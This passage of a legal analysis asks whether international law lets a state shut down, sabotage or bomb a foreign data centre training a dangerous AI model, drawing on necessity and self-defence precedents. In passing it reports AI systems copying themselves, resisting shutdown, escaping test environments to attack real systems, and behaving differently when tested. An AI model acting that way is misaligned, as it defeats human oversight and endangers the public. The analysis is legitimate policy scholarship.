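Lahmann also asks whether the United States could destroy the server for Norway if Norway lacked the necessary code. He would reserve the plea for the state in danger, so the United States could at most help Norway destroy the server. This limit might matter less in an AI emergency. If A's ally believed that the same system threatened its own population, it could plead necessity on its own behalf.

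### Where the three measures fall

A state can plead necessity for temporarily shutting down the chips but not for the bombing, and whether it can do so for corrupting the training run is disputed. The table also includes a permanent shutdown, because the legal position changes if the chips never work again.

| State A's measure | Is it a use of force? | Can A plead necessity? |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the chips temporarily, with no lasting damage | Almost certainly not | Yes |
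| Disabling the chips permanently | Disputed; yes, if loss of function is enough | Disputed |
| Corrupting the training run | Probably not, unless it leads to physical damage or injury | Disputed, partly because the loss is permanent |
| Bombing the data centre | Yes | No, on the prevailing view |

Even if necessity can excuse force, A must still show that it meets the conditions of Article 25. Arimatsu and Schmitt read the "only way" condition as requiring A to choose the measure that does least harm to other states if several are about equally likely to work. On this reading, A could not defend corrupting the training run if a temporary shutdown would have averted the danger just as well.

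The classification also depends on the operation's effects. If the data centre runs a hospital's systems as well as the company's AI training, even a brief shutdown could kill patients. A tribunal that looked at scale and effects might then treat the shutdown as force, so A would need to know what else the chips were running before switching them off.

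## Would dangerous AI training meet the conditions for necessity?

State A's plea would be strongest if it temporarily shut down the chips after an AI system had escaped its developer's control. If A had only forecasts of disaster, its plea would almost certainly fail, because A could not prove the peril and would still have lawful ways to respond. The difficult case is when tests show that a nearly finished model is dangerous.

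Since most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse force, A could realistically use the plea only for a temporary shutdown or for corrupting the training run without causing physical damage. The duties to respect sovereignty and not to intervene do not expressly exclude the plea. A would have little trouble showing an essential interest. In the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice accepted Hungary's concern for the environment of one region as an essential interest, and the survival of A's population matters far more. B would focus its objections on the peril, the alternatives, the harm to others and A's own conduct.

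### Has anyone established a peril?

A tribunal would probably start with the most official assessment available, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The report defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition but cautions that such situations will vary in severity and not always end in catastrophe. So A would have to prove both that people could lose control of this system and that grave harm would follow.

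Some of the evidence favours A. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites recent experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist being shut down or improve the software around them. In 2026, AI companies and government testers also disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and attacked real computer systems. A could point to things AI systems have already done, whereas Hungary could only predict how an unfinished dam would behave.

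B would reply that those were other models, and that an agent that breaks out of a test is still far from unstoppable. Judge Herczegh's evidence from other dams did not persuade the majority in the Danube case.

Other evidence favours B. According to ASIS International's summary of work by Bengio and colleagues, *2026 international safety report*, experts disagree widely about loss of control, with some calling it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to matter. Another summary, AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, adds that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues published that assessment in February 2026, so a tribunal would want to know whether it still applied to the model in State B.

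*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher of MIRI (2025), is at the pessimistic end. It regards loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and human extinction as the likely result. Most experts who give such warnings are less confident. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues for regulation because of the risk of extinction, but acknowledges that most of these experts do not claim a high probability and say only that nobody can dismiss the risk. It also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

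None of this would be enough if A had only forecasts. Surveys show that many experts are worried, but A would have to explain how this particular run would lead to disaster. In the Danube case the Court quoted the International Law Commission's requirement that the peril be a threat "at the actual time", and general predictions about AI do not meet that requirement.

A's case would be considerably stronger if testers found that the nearly finished model could break into well-defended networks, copy itself to outside servers and hide this from its developers. A could then describe step by step how the harm would happen, which Hungary's scientists could not do for the upper Danube. A would still have to show that the model was likely to use these abilities, which the Singapore Consensus treats as a separate question from whether a model has them.

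According to AI Governance Tracker's summary, models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be misleading. This gives B good reason to be careful, but it does not help A much in court, because suspecting that a model behaves differently outside tests does not prove that it does.

A would also have to show that the peril was imminent. A training run may have a known end date, but finishing it harms nobody if the company keeps the model contained. A could argue that it must act before the run ends because a finished model is easy to copy. The majority did not adopt a similar argument that Herczegh made about waiting for the dam, so A would have a stronger case if it had evidence that the company was about to release the model or could not contain it.

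Once a system is acting outside its developer's control, A no longer has to prove that control could be lost, but it must still prove that the danger is grave. An escaped system that sends spam is only a nuisance, but one that is breaking into the computers that run A's power stations is plainly a grave peril, and A would not have to wait for the power to fail.

### What could A see from outside?

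Barnett and Scher think that rival AI projects are probably fairly visible at present, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips. They warn that this could change. Even now, a satellite image can show a data centre and its power supply but not what the chips are calculating, so a company training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions.

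A would therefore need the company's records, an insider or a spy. Secret intelligence may convince A's government, but a tribunal will give it little weight unless A reveals enough for the judges to check it and for B to respond.

In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain could not investigate freely in waters that Albania controlled, so the ICJ let it rely more on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. A could ask for the same treatment because B controls access to the data centre. This might help A prove what the company was doing, but it would help much less with predicting what the model would do next, because even experts with full access may disagree about that.

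### What if experts put the risk between 1% and 30%?

Suppose informed estimates of the chance of catastrophe from State B's training run range from 1% to 30%, and the catastrophe would kill all 50 million people in State A. Whether the run meets the conditions for necessity depends on which test the tribunal applies.

Under the wording of the Gabčíkovo judgment, State A's plea of necessity would probably fail at every estimate in the range. Even a catastrophe with a 30% probability is not "certain and inevitable", as the Court requires of a distant peril. If the danger were only days away, State A could rely on the Court's less strict phrase, "sufficiently certain". But some of the estimates are thirty times as high as others, so a tribunal could easily conclude that nobody had established the peril.

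The International Law Commission's commentary allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence clearly establishes the peril, so A's case depends partly on why the experts disagree. If they all agree that the model can escape and cause a catastrophe, and disagree only about whether it will, A has a reasonable case, especially if the experts who know the model best put the probability close to 30%. But the experts who put it at 1% may believe that the model lacks the necessary abilities, and give 1% only because they could be wrong. The experts would then disagree about whether there is a danger at all, and A would probably lose.

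An expected-harm test multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the number of deaths it would cause. If it would kill 50 million people, State A faces 500,000 expected deaths at a probability of 1% and 15 million at 30%. If a short shutdown would kill 100 people by disrupting other services, State A easily passes the test at both probabilities. It would pass at any probability above two in a million (100 divided by 50 million), and nobody can check an estimate that small.

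A fuller calculation would include the risk of war and the possibility that stopping the run achieves little. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that B mistakes the shutdown for the start of an attack and begins a war that kills 20 million people. That adds 20,000 expected deaths to the 100 from disrupted services. Suppose also that rivals are close behind, so stopping this run has only a 1 in 50 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A would then expect to save 10,000 lives if the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and 300,000 if it is 30%. Stopping the run would now be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents at 1%, but far fewer at 30%.

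The result of an expected-harm calculation depends on the chance of catastrophe, the chance of war and the value of delaying the training, none of which anyone can measure well. A court therefore has good reason not to accept expected harm in place of proof of the peril. The calculation is more useful once a state has proved that the danger exists and the court has to compare it with the harm done to others.

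### Does the precautionary principle help?

A could argue that it should not need so much proof, because under the precautionary principle, which Hungary also invoked, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive action. The principle emerged in environmental law in the 1980s and later spread to areas such as chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues want to apply it to AI, even though scientists dispute whether AI threatens human survival at all, because proof might come too late.

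Druzin and colleagues also argue that states have a duty to regulate AI, relying mainly on the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to license and supervise dangerous activities, such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. The UN Human Rights Committee requires them to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. Druzin and colleagues point out that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) the Committee considered the danger from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to act.

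The argument is a convincing reason for governments to investigate the risk and supervise AI companies, but it is less convincing as proof that the law already requires strict limits on training. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act or merely permits them to. It is also uncertain whether the principle is customary law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative decision on the point, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards customary status.

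If Druzin and colleagues are right, A has a legal complaint against B. They cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has said that a state can be responsible for serious harm abroad from activities on its territory. If B ignored credible warnings about the company, A could claim that B had breached its duty of care, and A might be able to take countermeasures.

A would not gain a right to carry out B's duty. The state with authority over the activity has the duty to pass laws, issue licences and supervise companies, and A cannot lawfully do those things on B's territory without B's consent. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ held that states must do what they reasonably can to prevent genocide, even abroad, but only within the limits of international law. It would be odd if a disputed risk from AI gave states more freedom than genocide does.

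Precaution would not reverse the burden of proof either. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry argued that the state creating a danger should have to prove its activity safe, because it may hold most of the information. This reasoning suits AI well, since the company in B has the test results. But the ICJ declined to let precaution reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on a shared river.

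The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. However, he was writing about domestic regulation, not interference in another country.

### What could A try first?

Before interfering with the run, A could warn B, ask to inspect the data centre, restrict trade, go to the Security Council or seek a court order. Manton reads the "only way" condition to mean that each of these alternatives defeats A's plea of necessity only if it was feasible and would have worked.

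For the United States and China, the obvious alternative is the process that began when their leaders discussed AI in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former US officials thought talks would help Washington better understand China's progress and its risks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that talks had taken place by 21 September. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI while officials discussed them.

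Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned another exchange by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

As of 17 November, the talks were still due that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

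This process would make it much harder for either country to plead necessity against the other based on forecasts. The ICJ held even unfinished negotiations against Hungary, so the talks could weaken a plea without being close to success. The talks would matter less if a dangerous run was due to finish before the next meeting. A government that had publicly rejected guardrails would also struggle to argue that the other side's refusal to accept them had left it no choice.

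Inspection would be a better alternative than general talks because it addresses A's lack of evidence. If B let independent experts examine the model and agreed to pause the run while they worked, A could not plead necessity. If B refused after a specific and credible warning, A could say that it had tried this alternative. But the refusal would not prove that the model was dangerous, since B may have ordinary commercial or military reasons for secrecy.

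A can usually stop selling chips to B without breaching general international law, though a trade agreement may limit its freedom to do so. But export controls and other sanctions work slowly and do little about chips that are already in the data centre. They are realistic alternatives when A has only forecasts, but much less realistic when the model is weeks from completion.

The Security Council can meet within hours, so A should normally ask it for help. If B has a veto and is certain to use it, a binding resolution is not a real alternative. Even then, a failed request would show that A had tried, and the meeting might put pressure on B to accept a pause.

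A court may also act quickly if it has jurisdiction. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up the MOX plant, a nuclear fuel factory beside the Irish Sea. In less than a month the Tribunal ordered both countries to consult and exchange information about the risks, because "prudence and caution" required it, but it did not stop the plant. A similar order would give State A some of the evidence it lacks but would not halt the training run.

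Lahmann accepts that a state may skip a warning if there are strong signs that it would be futile or counterproductive. This exception could cover a company that A knows would copy the model elsewhere if warned, but it cannot apply to every AI company, because then states would never have to warn one.

If a system has already escaped, warning B is usually A's best first step. B's own population is in danger, and B can shut down its data centres faster and more thoroughly than A can. B might also agree to let A help, and A could then rely on that consent. A's plea of necessity becomes strong only if B refuses, cannot act or takes too long.

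### Would stopping one run avert the danger?

A measure that does not work cannot be the only way to avert a peril. A temporary shutdown may achieve little, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. The company could resume training from the latest copy once the chips were working again, or move that copy to another data centre. The effect of corrupting the run would last longer if nobody noticed, but a company that found the damage could return to an earlier copy.

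A bigger problem is that stopping one training run may not remove the danger. It might if the danger comes from a particular flaw in B's model, but if it comes from superintelligence in general, a rival company may create the same danger a few months later. Barnett and Scher believe that only an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If they are right, the danger is very serious, but a single shutdown would not avert it.

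A could reply that the shutdown was one part of a larger plan. Lahmann describes an argument by Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, made about economic crises, that complicated crises require several measures together, so a tribunal that examines each measure separately will never find that it was the only way to respond. The argument also applies to AI, provided that A really has a plan, such as a pause followed by inspections and negotiations with all the leading developers, and can explain what the extra time was for.

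This reasoning supports a temporary shutdown more than corrupting the training run. A pause of a few weeks could give inspectors time to examine the model, and the company could resume training if they found nothing wrong. Ruining the model would give A the same amount of time, but it would harm B more and leave the inspectors less to examine.

### What else runs on the chips?

Even if A proves the peril, A must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of another state to which it owes the obligation. The company's income is unlikely to be an essential interest. Hospitals, emergency services and payment systems are more likely to qualify, and a large data centre may support all of them, in B and elsewhere.

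Backup systems may not fully replace a service that people have come to depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. A hospital that suddenly lost such a tool might do worse than it had before adopting it. One study is not enough to estimate how many patients a shutdown would harm, but it shows why A should not assume that doctors could simply go back to their old methods.

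B's population would also benefit if A prevented a real catastrophe. This makes the balance more favourable to A than it was to Hungary, which wanted to protect its own environment at its partner's expense. If A has proved that the system threatens millions of people in both countries, a tribunal is likely to accept a few hours of disruption. It should be much less willing to accept a shutdown that lasts for weeks, or one that A could have limited to the chips used for training.

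A should therefore leave essential services running where possible and be ready to restore the rest. If patients are likely to die, B could also object that the shutdown is a use of force.

### Can a country in the AI race plead necessity?

Suppose State A allows its own leading AI companies to train models like the one in B. B would argue that A helped create the race, and that the company in B is taking risks because A's companies are close behind. If A's contribution was substantial, A cannot plead necessity even if the danger is real.

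B's argument is strong if A has encouraged its companies to go faster or removed safety rules that might have slowed them. If A called AI training in B too dangerous but continued to subsidise training at home, a tribunal could be as sceptical of A as the ICJ was of Hungary's sudden change of course.

Hosting a laboratory should not always be enough to defeat the plea. If A licensed its laboratories, required safety tests and stopped comparable runs before it interfered in B, its contribution to the danger from B's company might be only incidental. Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence, before a state's contribution defeated the plea, and Manton would require even more. On either view, a country that had regulated its companies carefully would have a much stronger plea than one that had not.

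Selling the chips is a more direct contribution, because B's company could not have trained the model without them. But a seller also supplies thousands of customers who do nothing dangerous, so its responsibility should depend on what it knew and when. A government that approved the sale years earlier for ordinary business use has contributed less than one that approved it after learning what the company planned to train.

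The state that supplied the chips may be best able to switch them off, for instance through a feature its manufacturers built in. If any sale of chips ruled out a plea of necessity, the state with the mildest and most precise measure could never make that plea, while a state that knew less about the hardware might have to cause more damage. This is a good reason to ask how substantial the contribution was, as the Commission does, instead of denying the plea to every seller.

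A country that has no leading AI companies and sells no chips could most easily meet this condition, because its people's use of AI products would hardly count as a substantial contribution. But it would probably lack the intelligence to identify a dangerous run and the means to stop it. If a chip-producing ally switched off the hardware on its behalf, the ally would need its own defence, which might be weaker because B could point to the ally's contribution to the race.

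### What A could expect at each stage

The table assumes that A's measures stay below the threshold of force.

| | A has only forecasts | Tests show that the model is dangerous | A system is outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an essential interest at stake? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a grave and imminent peril? | No | Possibly, if A can show how the harm would occur and that it is near | Yes, if the system can cause grave harm |
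| Is it the only way? | No | Possibly, if B has refused a pause and inspection and a halt would work | Possibly, if B will not or cannot act and the system still depends on the chips |
| Does the balance of interests favour A? | Probably not | Probably, for a short shutdown that spares essential services | Probably, unless the shutdown itself endangers many lives |
| Has A avoided contributing substantially? | Depends on A's own AI and chip policies | Depends on A's own AI and chip policies | Depends on A's own AI and chip policies |
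| **Plea for a temporary shutdown** | Fails | Arguable but difficult | Strongest case |
| **Plea for corrupting the training run** | Fails | Weak, because a shutdown would usually do less harm | Usually fails, because it would not stop a system that is already running |

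## When may a state use force before it is attacked?

Since necessity probably cannot excuse an air raid, State A would have to justify bombing the data centre as self-defence, although nobody has attacked State A. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an armed attack is imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. Some governments and scholars reject any right to strike first. Nearly everyone in this debate cites the *Caroline* incident.

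### The raid on the *Caroline*

In December 1837, after a failed rebellion in Upper Canada (now part of Ontario), the rebel leader William Lyon Mackenzie took refuge on Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. American sympathisers joined him there, and the steamboat *Caroline* carried men and supplies to the island from the American shore. On the night of 29 December a British force went looking for the boat and found it moored at Schlosser, in New York State. They drove off the people on board, set the boat on fire and sent it down the river towards Niagara Falls. At least one American, Amos Durfee, died in the raid.

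The US government demanded an explanation in January 1838. *The case of Alexander McLeod* records that Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, forwarded an account by the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, who called the raid a necessary measure of self-defence. Forcese writes in *Impasse* that Britain also produced a sworn statement as evidence of what the boat had been about to do. An American captured in the raid swore that he had heard the watch tell the crew to sleep well, because they would be ferrying more men to the island the next day.

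The dispute became dangerous in November 1840, when New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with Durfee's murder. In March 1841 Fox demanded McLeod's release, arguing that the raid was a public act for which only Britain, and no individual, was responsible. Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, largely accepted that argument in his reply of 24 April but denied that Britain had justified the raid. A jury acquitted McLeod that October.

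Webster's reply contains the *Caroline* formula, which has two parts. The first is necessity, which determines whether a state may use force at all. Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The second is proportionality, which limits how much force it may use. Britain would also have to show that its men had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive", because an act justified by necessity "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it". Webster wanted Britain to prove, for example, that its men could not have warned the people on board, waited for daylight, or seized the boat instead of burning it.

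Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to Washington in 1842 to settle this and other disputes, accepted Webster's principles in a letter of 28 July but argued that the raid had satisfied them. He asked how long a man must wait for the authorities when an attacker is striking him from land the victim has no right to enter. The British had also expected to find the boat at Navy Island, in their own waters. Ashburton regretted that Britain had not immediately explained itself and apologised. Webster agreed on 6 August to let the matter rest, but the two governments never agreed on whether the raid had met the rule now named after it.

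### Does the formula still count?

One objection to the formula is that it dates from 1841, when a state could lawfully go to war for almost any reason. Britain needed an excuse for the raid only because it wanted to stay at peace with the United States. The formula is therefore weak evidence of which exceptions states meant to keep in the UN Charter. The same objection weakens the raid as a precedent for necessity.

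The *Caroline* raid was also probably not anticipatory. The rebels had already occupied a British island and fired on the Canadian shore, so by destroying the boat the British cut the supply line of an attack in progress. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a former British government lawyer at the London think tank Chatham House, prepared the influential *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (2005) after consulting British lawyers and scholars. *Principles* notes that even people who deny a right of anticipatory self-defence may accept that a state that has suffered one attack can use force to prevent the next. On that view, the raid is not a precedent for a state that has not been attacked.

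Both objections are historically sound, but the formula's authority today rests mostly on how courts and governments have used it since. In 1946 the Nuremberg Tribunal quoted Webster when defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. It rejected the defence because Germany had not acted to prevent an imminent landing. Governments still cite the formula, though few can mean it literally. No government could organise a military operation with "no moment for deliberation", and the raid on the *Caroline* itself took planning.

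### Three readings of Article 51

The dispute is over how to read two phrases in Article 51, "inherent right" and "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state may not use force until an attack has begun. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) attributes this position to the scholars Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup. The Belgian scholar Olivier Corten also holds it. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than a hundred member states, insisted in 2005 that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51.

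The main argument for this reading is that the drafters would have had no reason to mention an armed attack if the word "inherent" had preserved every older right of self-defence. A second, practical argument is that other states can usually verify that an attack has begun, whereas a government that acts on its judgement of a rival's preparations may be wrong and start the war it feared.

Even a rule that requires an actual attack can allow force before anyone fires, because the attack can begin earlier. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor, since Japan had already committed itself to the attack. Wilmshurst observes that many who insist on an actual attack would count active preparations at an advanced stage as an attack, if the attacker has the intent and the capability. In practice, they may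 differ little from those who allow force against an imminent attack.

That second position has more support among the governments that have stated a view. Derek Bowett, a British international lawyer, argued in 1958 that the Charter left the older right intact, and that no state can be expected to wait for a first attack that might destroy its ability to respond. Christopher Greenwood, who took part in the Chatham House study and later became a judge of the ICJ, also accepts a right to act against an imminent attack. Judge Stephen Schwebel noted in his *Nicaragua* dissent that Article 51 does not contain the words "if, and only if, an armed attack occurs".

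In 2004 a panel that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed to study new threats concluded that a state may take military action if the threatened attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the action is proportionate. Annan agreed in 2005. But the UN's members did not take up the point at their summit that year, and declared only that the Charter was sufficient to deal with all threats.

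The United States went further in its National Security Strategy of 2002. It argued that terrorists and hostile states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without the visible mobilisation that used to warn victims. It would therefore act even without knowing when or where the enemy would strike, and would be less willing to wait when the threat was greater. The strategy called this "pre-emptive", but much of it was preventive self-defence because it covered threats that were not yet imminent.

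Annan's panel said that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take that evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, there would by definition still be time for persuasion, negotiation and deterrence. The panel thought unilateral preventive action was too dangerous to world order, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Wilmshurst adds that nobody can judge afterwards whether a preventive strike was lawful, because the threat it was meant to stop never took shape.

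Even Britain, the closest ally of the United States, rejected this third position. In March 2003 its Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, advised the government that international law recognised no right of pre-emption beyond a response to an imminent attack. The United States relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq that month.

### What do states do and say?

Governments that strike first have seldom based their case on anticipation alone. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States preferred to rely on the approval of the Organization of American States for its naval quarantine. When Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, it initially told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved first, although many lawyers now cite that war as an example of anticipatory self-defence. Israel's 1981 raid on the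 Osirak reactor is a clearer test, because Israel argued that it had acted to remove a future danger.

More recently, governments have set out their views in statements on cyber operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit quotes several that address the timing of self-defence.

| State | When may the victim act? |
|---|---|
| Switzerland (2021) | Only if an armed attack occurs first |
| Germany (2021) | When an attack is imminent, but not against a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated one |
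| France (2019) | In exceptional circumstances, when an attack is certain, about to begin and serious enough in its potential effects |
| Brazil (2021) | When an attack is actual or imminent; no right of preventive self-defence |
| Australia (2020) | When the attacker is clearly committed and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself effectively |

Germany's two conditions are hard to reconcile unless, as Dinstein argues, an attacker can initiate an attack before launching it. Of the five governments' positions, Australia's would allow a state to act earliest, but it still requires an attacker that has committed to attacking. None of the five claims a right to use force against a danger that might develop later.

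### What has the International Court decided?

The ICJ has never ruled on whether a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States said it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica when it mined Nicaraguan ports and supported rebels against Nicaragua's government. Both sides argued only about attacks that had allegedly already happened, so the Court expressed no view on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent one (para. 194).

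The Court applied its "scale and effects" test to armed bands, holding that a state that sends them across a border commits an armed attack if the operation is on the scale of an attack by regular troops. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful use of force or intervention. A state therefore cannot claim to be preventing an armed attack if the conduct it expects would not amount to one.

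*Armed Activities* (2005) came closer to the question. Uganda, whose troops had occupied parts of the eastern Congo, said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found that Congo was not responsible for the rebels' attacks. It also called the operation's aims, as set out in an internal Ugandan document, "essentially preventative". They included stopping Sudan from using Congolese territory to destabilise Uganda. But Uganda insisted that it was not relying on an anticipated attack, so the Court again left the question open.

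The Court nevertheless held in paragraph 148 that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect "perceived security interests" outside the article's strict limits, and that the state has other means, including recourse to the Security Council. Supporters of the strictest reading can cite this passage, but it does not settle whether an imminent attack falls within those limits. The passage is much harder to reconcile with the 2002 American strategy than with the view that an imminent attack does.

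The Court has also left some doubt about who can commit an armed attack. In its 2004 opinion on the Israeli wall, it described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. Wilmshurst argues that this does not rule out self-defence against private groups, since the *Caroline* dispute concerned an armed band and the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She would allow it only if the attack is large-scale and the host state is unable or unwilling to stop the group. Judges Kooijmans and Simma took a similar view in *Armed Activities*, but Brazil rejects it.

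### How "imminent" came to mean more than "soon"

Lawyers traditionally understood imminence as closeness in time. A government that saw troops gathering at its border had to wait until they were about to cross. This test works badly for weapons that arrive without warning. A cyber operation may take milliseconds, so a victim that waits until the attacker is about to press the key will not be able to act in time.

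Under Wilmshurst's principles, timing is therefore only part of the test. A state may use force if any further delay would leave it unable to defend itself effectively. It may consider how grave the threatened attack is, whether the attacker has finished weapons or only components, and whether the attack is likely to come without warning. Geography and the attacker's past record can also matter. Possessing weapons of mass destruction does not make an attack imminent if the owner has no hostile intent, but the difficulty of determining intent and the consequences of misjudging it are relevant.

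In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a list of factors for judging whether an attack by a non-state group is imminent. They were how immediate the threat was, how probable the attack was, whether it belonged to a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much harm it would do, and whether the state was likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to others. He thought an attack could be imminent even if the victim did not know where it would happen or what form it would take, provided there was a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it.

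The British government publicly adopted this approach in January 2017, after the United States had endorsed the same factors in 2016. Jeremy Wright, then the Attorney General, said in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* that terrorists no longer needed months of planning and were often opportunists without fixed targets. But he denied that Britain was claiming a right to prevent threats from materialising.

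The last-window test is the most definite version of this idea. Michael Schmitt, who directed the *Tallinn Manual* project, had proposed the test in earlier work, and the manual's commentary on Rule 73 uses it. Schmitt (2017) explains in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* that an attack is imminent if the attacker is capable of an armed attack, the attacker intends to carry one out, and the victim is about to lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, force is preventive and therefore unlawful.

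In his example, a state has highly reliable evidence that another state will launch devastating cyber operations in the near future, and it reasonably concludes that it could not stop them once they had begun. It may act now, even though it does not know when they will begin.

### Is this prevention under another name?

Critics complain that a government can now call an attack imminent when it is neither close nor specific. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"* objects that Wright's speech blurs two very different meanings of the word. In *Most significant shift in a generation*, the campaign group Rights Watch (UK) says that an imminent attack is a specific one in the foreseeable future, and that the British position is "dangerously eroding" the limits on force. A study by Chris O'Meara of the University of Exeter, reported in 2022 in Crisis Response Journal's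 *Multilateral consensus needed urgently*, found that Britain and its allies urgently needed to explain how they would respond to "imminent" attacks.

Wright replied that a government has a duty to protect its citizens and cannot be required to identify the exact target and hour of an attack before it acts. Supporters of the last-window test can add that a deadline based only on time is arbitrary. If an enemy has decided to attack and the victim can stop it today but not tomorrow, it should make little difference whether the enemy planned to strike next week or next month.

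This reply is persuasive as long as the evidence of intent is strong. Suppose a country learns that a hostile neighbour will move its missiles next week into bunkers too deep to destroy, and the country has no other defence against them. If the neighbour's leaders have already ordered an attack for the spring, next week is the last chance to stop it, and the test lets the threatened country strike months ahead. If they only want to protect their missiles, the test forbids a strike. But satellite photographs of the bunkers would look the same in both cases. A frightened government will be tempted to infer intent from capability, and the test would then permit preventive force after all.

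Bethlehem set no minimum for any of his factors, so a government could argue that the enormous scale of a possible attack makes up for its low probability. That is much the same reasoning as in the American strategy of 2002. The argument is harder to make under Schmitt's version, because he requires every condition to be met.

Bethlehem was also writing about non-state groups, and Wright adopted his factors for that purpose. A terrorist organisation that has attacked repeatedly has already shown its intent, which makes it more reasonable to act without knowing the next target. Applying Bethlehem's factors to a state at peace with its neighbour should require far more evidence that the state has decided to attack, because it has not shown that intent.

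Most of these lawyers do agree on what kind of evidence a government needs. Wilmshurst says the threatened state should make the initial decision itself, in good faith and on grounds that others can assess objectively. It should publish as much of its evidence as it reasonably can. Some intelligence has to stay secret, but the more far-reaching and irreversible the action, the more a state should accept the burden of justifying it.

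### How much force may the state use?

Even when an attack is imminent, a state may use force only if it is necessary, so it may not use force if a peaceful measure is likely to work. According to Schmitt, a state whose passive cyber defences are already defeating an attack may not respond in a way that amounts to force. Necessity also means that the right of self-defence ends once an attack is over, unless the victim reasonably expects further attacks in the same campaign. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found that the United States' operations were not necessary because they began months after El Salvador had repulsed the rebels' main offensive.

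The International Court of Justice applied the necessity condition strictly in *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States said that Iran had used the platforms to help attack ships. It had complained to Iran about minelaying and attacks on neutral shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms. The Court took this as a sign that the United States had not considered the platforms a necessary target. It also held that a state has no "measure of discretion" in deciding what is necessary.

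Proportionality limits the scale of the response. Wilmshurst explains that the force, taken as a whole, must not exceed what is needed to stop or avert the attack. It need not match the harm the victim has suffered, because self-defence is not punishment and may require more force than the attacker used. Many lawyers add that the damage must not be excessive compared with the harm expected from the attack. A state that could prevent a minor border raid only by destroying a city would fail this second requirement, even if it had no gentler option.

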